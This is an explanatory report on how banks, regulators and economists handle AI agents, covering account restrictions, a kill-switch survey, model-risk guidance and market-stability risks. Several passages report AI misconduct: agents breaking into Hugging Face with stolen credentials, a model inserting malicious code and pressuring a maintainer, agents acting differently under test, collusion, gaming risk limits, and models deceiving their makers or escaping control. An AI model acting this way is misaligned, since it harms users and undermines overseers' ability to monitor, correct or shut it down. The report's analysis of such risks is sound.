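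Customers use Erica about 200 million times a quarter. Even if it were right 99.9% of the time, it would give about 200,000 wrong answers a quarter, or more than 2,000 a day. Theodora Lau, a consultant, warned that some banks measure success by how many phone calls their software avoids, and by that measure a quick wrong answer counts as a success.

Moynihan said that a human had to be involved in anything requiring real judgement, and that "we keep it constrained enough to give the right answers". This rule is sensible, though somewhat inconvenient for the bank. He also expects to replace Erica with free-form agentic AI someday. The list of 700 questions will then no longer protect customers, and the bank will depend much more on testing, permissions and monitoring.

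### Customers' own agents

In mid-October, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Charles Schwab barred outside AI agents from moving money. These are agents that customers themselves use, such as Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September. Citi said it does not let them "log into a customer's account or transact directly" (Sunil, 2026, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*). Customers can still let approved services read their account information, but those services cannot move money.

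The banks' stated reason was customer safety. Moynihan told CNBC on 14 October that "there should be a human in the loop to authorize money moving out" of an account. He did not want customers coming back to say that an agent had moved their money and they had no idea why or where. Dimon spoke of possibly thousands of rogue agents and said JPMorgan would block outside agents until it had built tools to protect customers.

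Nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America will keep restricting agents' access while it works out who is liable. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the electricity bill and the agent pays a forged bill instead. The customer authorised the agent but not that payment, and the bank, the customer and the agent's developer can each blame the other two.

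A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that large banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had willingly given the agent a password, so "unauthorised" meant against the bank's rules. But some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills relied on unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms, although the same sources said it had begun to block outside agents.

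Mills found that many banks cannot reliably tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, and that they have trouble telling agents from people. That makes the ban hard to enforce. Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS, but nobody can count the agents it mistakes for customers. Banks are also planning for the "day after" a serious failure, so they can quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access.

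The banks had a commercial reason too. According to 财联社's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), a Chinese report on the restrictions, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them around $47 billion a year. A household with $10,000 in an average current account earns $10 a year, but it would earn $330 to $500 if an AI agent moved the money to an account paying between 3.3% and 5%.

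Several banks had told regulators that they feared this, though in June executives at PNC and Citizens had still doubted it. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle money, so it does not object to automatic transfers as such. It should be able to supervise its own tool more easily than a third party's, and Smart Cash will presumably not move deposits to competitors.

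Safety and commercial interest both favour the ban, so the ban alone doesn't show how much each counted. Blocking payments while allowing read-only access makes as much sense for protecting deposits as for preventing errors. If the banks let outside agents move money once it is clear who is liable, that would be good evidence that safety was the main reason.

### The survey behind the 72% figure

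Outsiders have little evidence of how well these controls work across the industry. The best-known figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's survey. American Banker cited it in a headline as showing that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting, but the survey doesn't support that claim.

Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products and services to banks. In April 2026 it surveyed 230 US banking professionals, from community banks with less than $1 billion in assets to institutions with more than $50 billion. It asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Each respondent gave one answer.

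| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.83% | 87 |
| Procedures for a model kill switch | 34.35% | 79 |
| Putting things right for customers, or preparing for hostile attacks | 27.82% | 64 |

The 72% is the sum of the top two rows. Respondents had to name a weakest area even if their bank was well prepared in all of them, and someone whose bank had no kill switch might still have chosen reporting. The share of banks that cannot shut down a model could therefore be well below or well above 34%. The respondents were also individuals, and some may have worked for the same bank.

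The sponsor helped cause the confusion. Its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), claims that the 34% said kill-switch procedures "aren't in place", but the survey did not include that question. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, later correctly described the result as showing the areas where respondents felt least prepared.

The figure still has some value. If bankers thought all four areas were equally weak, any two would attract about half the answers, and with 230 respondents that share would rarely differ by more than seven points by chance. Bankers evidently think that reporting and stopping a failing model are weaker than the other two areas. This is worrying because AI agents can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

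In the same survey, 33% of respondents said agents without enough human checks were most dangerous in lending, and 30% said debt collection. People behind on their debts are poorly placed to contest an agent's mistake. Another 13% said they had not deployed agents yet.

American Banker printed no reply from a bank. Its story quotes Meghji, Chabria and Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer. Chabria and Duffus said banks were deploying AI faster than they were building controls, and all three work for firms that could profit if banks agreed. A bank could answer them by publishing how long it took to stop an AI agent the last time it rehearsed doing so.

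### What these controls can reach

Banks' precautions cover much of what people at AI labs feared in September, but only when the harm occurs inside a bank or is done to one.

| Danger | What banks do about it | What they leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pursues its task by means nobody wanted | Limit permissions, require approval, monitor, shut off | Actions that look correct to the person approving them |
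| Someone uses AI to attack a bank | Test with Mythos and patch faster | Flaws that the attacker finds first |
| A swarm of agents hijacks computers across the internet | Patch, and plan how to restore customers' access | Most other people's computers |
| A lab loses control of its own model | Nothing directly | Everyone, including the bank |

Patching helps more people than the table suggests. Mythos finds flaws in banks' own programs and in open-source code that many organisations share. If a bank reports a flaw in open-source code and the maintainers fix it, every user can install the fix, which would leave fewer computers for Amodei's swarm to hijack. By sharing their findings, the banks slightly reduce one of the dangers he described, whatever their motive.

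Banks can do much less about a model that escapes its makers. A bank can list and test only the models it has. The permissions it sets apply only to its own systems, and its kill switch ends only its own use of a model, while copies keep running at the lab and for other customers. If a model escaped during a lab's internal testing, a bank might first hear of it from the news.

Contracts come closer to addressing the problem. Duffus wants banks to require suppliers to explain what a model does, report incidents and provide kill switches. Banks could also require labs to report incidents in internal testing, including those involving models the banks have not bought. They would then learn sooner about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and could delay buying the lab's next model, but they still could not shut down a model inside the lab.

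## What regulators, state officials and economists say

Banks have had to design their own controls for AI agents because the US banking agencies left agents out of their guidance on models. In September the attorneys general of 24 states asked Congress to regulate AI, partly to protect the financial system. A few weeks earlier, an economist had told central bankers how AI could make markets unstable. Most of the dangers they describe are to banks, markets and savers, and are much less severe than human extinction.

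### Guidance that leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on model risk management that US banks had used since 2011. According to the summary in the OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank should test a model during development and check that the model's method makes sense. Once the model is in use, the bank should compare its results with what happened. The bank should also make clear who is responsible for what, and check the models it buys as well as those it builds.

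The agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies can still step in when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This includes the credit-scoring programs that banks have used for decades to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because, the agencies say, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have no federal guidance on AI agents that can edit their records.

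The reason has some merit. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later, so detailed rules written in April could have been out of date by August. But advice would help bankers most when tools are new, because that is when they have the least experience with them.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies did not mean to let banks leave agents uncontrolled. The guidance supports this reading in a footnote, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, which tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out how to handle agents themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher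 Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. Hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so the growth rate is less alarming than it looks. The insurance gaps matter more, because a bank may have to pay for an agent's mistake itself.

In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including AI agents. That would be a step towards guidance, but the agencies would still have to review the responses before writing any. In November the Fed governor Michael Barr gave his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026).

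### The attorneys general's letter to Congress

As Pape noted, the state attorneys general want Congress to go the opposite way from the banking agencies. Their letter, dated 23 September, went to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses. Letitia James of New York led the group. Of the other 23 states, eight are in the West (Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington) and six in the Northeast (Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Vermont). Five are in the South (Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Virginia) and four in the Midwest (Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin). The District of Columbia and American Samoa also signed, making 26 in all. (The headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) is one state short of the article's own list.)

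The attorneys general wrote in their letter that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". American Banker's headline left out the words "could soon". *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026), the fullest account of the letter, does not describe any specific way AI would harm a bank or a market.

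The evidence in the letter comes from the labs. The attorneys general said that OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials, and that the company had played the incident down as a few agents pursuing a narrow goal. Outside researchers then found that more than 1,200 of its agents had worked together on more complex projects as early as May. According to the letter, OpenAI did not admit that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until the press reported it. The connection to banks is easy to make, since stolen credentials also open bank accounts, but the attorneys general seem to have left it to the reader.

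Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what they asked for:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
- government-led responses to AI incidents, with public findings
- safety leaders who can make critical decisions without having to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence
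- no federal override of state AI laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones

These demands contrast only loosely with the banking agencies' position. The attorneys general want the government to supervise the companies that build AI agents, while the agencies declined to advise banks on using them. Even if Congress met every demand, banks would still have no guidance on what their agents may do.

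Public findings would probably help banks most. A bank deciding whether to buy a lab's next model could read an official account of how the last one misbehaved instead of relying on the lab's account. New York has passed a law that requires developers, from 1 January 2027, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Republicans had also raised concerns about the break-in. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general demanded that Altman preserve OpenAI's records and halt some high-risk cybersecurity tests. They cited an interim report in which Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Only Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond signed both letters, so about 38 states have now signed at least one. OpenAI replied to the Republicans that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish its findings. When the September letter went out,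 the Trump administration had rejected calls for federal regulation.

### What Brunnermeier told central bankers

Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) describes a consensus among central bankers at their July meeting in Portugal that AI could cause problems they could not yet imagine. On 29 August, ten days before Coxon resigned, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier suggested what some of those problems might be at the Federal Reserve's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

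*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) centers on "asymmetric understanding". Economists usually assume that traders may know different facts but think about them in the same terms. An AI trained on most of what people have written can predict people fairly well, while people may have no terms for the AI's reasons. Brunnermeier gives the example of a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake, but that helped it win.

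Brunnermeier argues that AI agents differ from other things people happily use without understanding, because an agent may behave differently once it detects a test. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody could explain how it worked until 1971. Doctors could still trust trials of it, Brunnermeier says, because its effects don't change when someone studies it.

He describes several dangers that could follow.

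AI trading could make prices less informative. Investors know roughly why people sell bonds, so when the price of a bank's bonds falls, they infer that someone has bad news about the bank. If an AI sold for reasons no human could reconstruct, they could not tell from a falling price whether the bank was in trouble. Cautious investors might then leave the market, which would make it harder for everyone else to trade.

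Markets could also lose the buyers who normally stop a fall. When traders think a price has dropped too far, they buy, and the price steadies. To buy with confidence, they need some idea of why it dropped. Without one, they wait or sell too.

AI traders could collude without agreeing to. For example, two programs might each charge customers four cents to trade a share. When one cuts its price to three cents, the other matches it within a second and both earn less. After enough attempts, both learn to stay at four. Customers pay more, but prosecutors would find no messages between the programs and no readable record of intent.

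An AI trader could go rogue, as human traders have. Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995 by deceiving his employer, but an AI could cause large losses without intending to deceive anyone. Many banks limit a trader's value-at-risk, the loss he should exceed on no more than, say, one day in a hundred. A strategy that makes $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $500 million on the other would lose $301 million on average over the 200 days. But because the large loss happens less often than one day in a hundred, value-at-risk would show no risk. An AI told to earn as much as possible within the limit might well adopt such a strategy.

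Brunnermeier backs this up with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave agents internet access and turned off their suppliers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Banks would presumably leave the safeguards on, so 8% is not an estimate of how often their agents would misbehave.

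Central banks could be at a disadvantage too. Suppose large investment funds borrow heavily to buy bonds that would collapse in value if interest rates rose. A central bank that wants to raise rates to fight inflation has to choose between inflation and a wave of failures. Funds can already create this dilemma, partly by accident. Brunnermeier fears that AI agents that have read everything the central bank has published could create it deliberately and hide it until it is too late to avoid.

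Finally, the financial system could come to depend on a few labs. When one bank fails, its customers can go elsewhere, but a flaw in a widely used model would hit every bank that uses it at once. Switching the model off could be just as bad, because programs do most of the buying and selling in some markets, and a sudden stop would leave banks with half-finished trades and nobody to trade with. He calls a kill switch in those conditions an illusion. Shutting down one bank's agent is easier, because staff can usually take over its work.

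His remedies are mostly blunt. He would keep a separate, slower market for people so that trading could continue if AI trading broke down, though splitting the market would make trading more expensive in normal times. He is less keen on requiring human approval for large trades, because someone who cannot understand a trade will approve it blindly. He would also have central banks test whether lenders could cope if a widely used AI model failed or its maker suddenly withdrew it. That test looks cheap and useful even if the rest of his argument is wrong.

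Ann Saphir, who covered the talk, called it a plea for urgent action. Crosman (2026) reported on it in American Banker on 1 September, in *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*. Brunnermeier nonetheless thinks AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh the risks, and he thanks Anthropic's Claude Fable for comments on the paper.

He also calls his proposals speculative, and they are. The paper does not measure how much better AI traders understand people than people understand AI traders. Few of the British financial firms surveyed this year expected even to let agents carry out trades within twelve months. The gap in understanding may also not last. Go players later worked out AlphaGo's move and improved their own game by studying it. Traders might learn from AI in the same way, although a market can crash before they have time to study what the AI did.

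### How similar models could make banks sell together

Banks can cause a crash simply because their AI models are similar, even if every model is honest and does exactly what its owner wants. The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a May panel, lists this among its main questions. The numbers below are invented.

1. Ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same company bonds. Each relies on an AI model to decide when the bonds have become too risky.
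2. Bad news takes 2% off the price.
3. If the ten models differ, perhaps two banks sell $1 billion each and the others wait. Say the price falls 1% for every $2 billion sold. It drops another 1% or so and settles about 3% down.
4. If the models are alike, all ten banks sell $1 billion within the same hour. That is $10 billion, which takes off another 5%, and the price is now about 7% down.
5. The models treat the larger fall as new evidence of risk and advise selling again. Investors who might have bought cannot see why the price is falling, so they stay away.
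6. The banks still hold most of their bonds, and they have to value any that they keep for trading at the new price. Some banks now look weak, and their lenders start to ask for their money back.

Selling early is prudent for a single bank, and each model would pass the tests in the agencies' guidance, because those tests compare a model with its own bank's results. Spotting the danger requires looking at all ten banks together, so no bank could detect it alone, and examiners who checked one bank at a time would miss it even if the guidance covered AI agents.

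It is less clear that the AI that banks buy from labs would behave this way. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI in simulated experiments. The first used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly, keeps a score for each and increasingly chooses those that have produced the best results. These programs coordinated closely but were prone to bank-run dynamics, in which everyone withdraws because everyone else might. Large language models, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT, were less prone to runs but harder to predict.

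This is mildly reassuring about language models, but a simulation is much simpler than a market, and unpredictable traders bring problems of their own. The risk also depends on what banks use a model for. If all ten used Claude to sort their email, they could all suffer the same outage, but sharing the model would not lead them all to sell their bonds.

AI might even make such crises rarer. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) think it could either destabilise or steady the financial system, depending partly on how the authorities respond. They recommend that the authorities build their own AI, monitor how firms use theirs, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. In the example above, this lending could reach banks between the fourth and sixth steps, before any committee had time to meet. Brunnermeier would presumably worry that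 traders' AI would learn what triggers the lending.

### Flattering advice and "cognitive surrender"

AI can also weaken the judgement of the people who are supposed to supervise it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York held its annual conference on behaviour in finance on 6 October, as announced in *2026 Governance & Culture Reform Conference* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* that bank leaders and academics there warned about AI's effects on how banks are run. Campbell also cites research showing that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and make people's thinking more alike.

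A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with whoever is using it. A lending officer who hopes to approve a loan might ask it whether the case is strong and get five well-written reasons to think so. This makes him more confident, although he has learned nothing new about the borrower. His colleagues see a polished memo and become more confident too.

Cognitive surrender is the habit of accepting an AI's answer instead of thinking. In June, bank leaders were already starting to worry about a closely related problem, automation bias, according to *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026). Automation bias leads employees to overlook an AI's mistakes, whereas flattery from an AI makes them more likely to stick with their own. A second reader who has not used the assistant could catch both kinds of mistake.

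Surrender can look like good sense to each person who does it. Picture a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Each member, working alone, is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, because the others usually outvote whoever is wrong. Now give them all the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and let them follow it. Every member has become a better judge, but the committee has become a worse one, since it is now right only 80% of the time. (An assistant that was right 95% of the time would improve both.)

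The same arithmetic applies to banks that follow similar models into the same loans. It also creates a problem for a bank deciding how far to rely on AI, because the managers deciding may be asking AI for advice. The New York Fed returned to the subject in December, when three of its staff published *AI and Organizational Culture* (Collins-Garcia, Fitzpatrick and Imm, 2026), on the conference's lessons for judgement and accountability in financial firms.

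### The case for lighter rules

Compliance costs fall hardest on small banks. A bank with $500 million in assets might earn $5 million a year. If new rules forced it to hire one specialist at $200,000, the salary would take 4% of its profit, but a negligible share of Bank of America's. The banking agencies accept that small banks carry a heavier burden. They expect their guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC told community banks in 2025 that they do not have to re-examine every model each year.

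A size threshold makes sense when a bank's mistakes affect mainly its own customers, but less so when hundreds of small banks buy the same agent from the same supplier and can all make the same mistake at once. Supervisors could test a widely sold agent once and publish the result, which would cost small banks much less than each testing it themselves.

Without guidance, a bank may spend more on lawyers and consultants than it would have spent complying with a clear rule, and it may find out what examiners expected only after something has gone wrong.

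Supporters of lighter rules also point to the danger of falling behind. The first of the two American Banker opinion pieces notes that the agencies wrote the 2011 guidance to protect banks from bad models, whereas the new version includes the risk of not using them. This argument is persuasive for security work, because criminals can use a new model without anyone's approval, and a bank that had to spend six months validating its defences would give them a six-month head start.

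Fear of falling behind other banks is a weaker reason to oppose a rule, since the rule would bind them all. But it would not bind lenders and funds outside banking supervision, and customers could move to them. Brunnermeier observes that detailed bank regulation has already pushed risk into parts of finance that officials see less clearly.

He prefers rules that are simple but strict, because a clever AI can find more gaps in a long, finely tuned rulebook than in a short prohibition. A rule that no agent may change a supplier's payment details, for example, would fit in one sentence, cost a small bank little and still make sense after several new generations of models. The agencies' guidance doesn't cover agents. Some of the dangers agents pose are too complicated for simple rules, but the agencies could still have started with the simple ones in April.

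### Where financial dangers meet extinction

A financial crisis can put millions of people out of work, but people survive it and rebuild. Brunnermeier's account of markets describes nothing that would kill everyone, so a banker could accept all of it and still think Coxon is wrong.

The two subjects nevertheless start from the same concern. Brunnermeier's rogue trader is a system whose real aims differ from those its makers intended, which Anthropic's researchers also fear. He cites papers led by Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger for the theory and the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. The attorneys general, too, quoted Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction in a letter that also mentioned the financial system. A banker who worries about rogue trading agents has already accepted part of the argument behind the September warnings, but may still doubt that models will become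 capable enough for people to lose control of them altogether.

Banks' use of AI could also make a loss of control over AI slightly more likely. Brunnermeier describes a loop in which people hand more work to AI, the labs learn from that use and improve their models, and people then hand over more. If AI keeps pulling ahead of what society understands, he writes, in the limit "AI rather than humans is in control". He does not conclude that AI companies must slow down, because society could also learn faster. But one of his proposals would slow them anyway, by keeping any new model off the market until supervisors had a more capable one.

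Banks' dependence on AI seems the most serious connection. Suppose a lab finds that a widely used model is deceiving its makers, and the government wants every copy switched off that afternoon. If payments, lending and trading all run on the model, the order could cause a financial crisis, and officials might hesitate while the model kept running. The order would be easier to give if banks could still work without the model, and Brunnermeier's proposed test of a model's sudden withdrawal would show which banks can do this.
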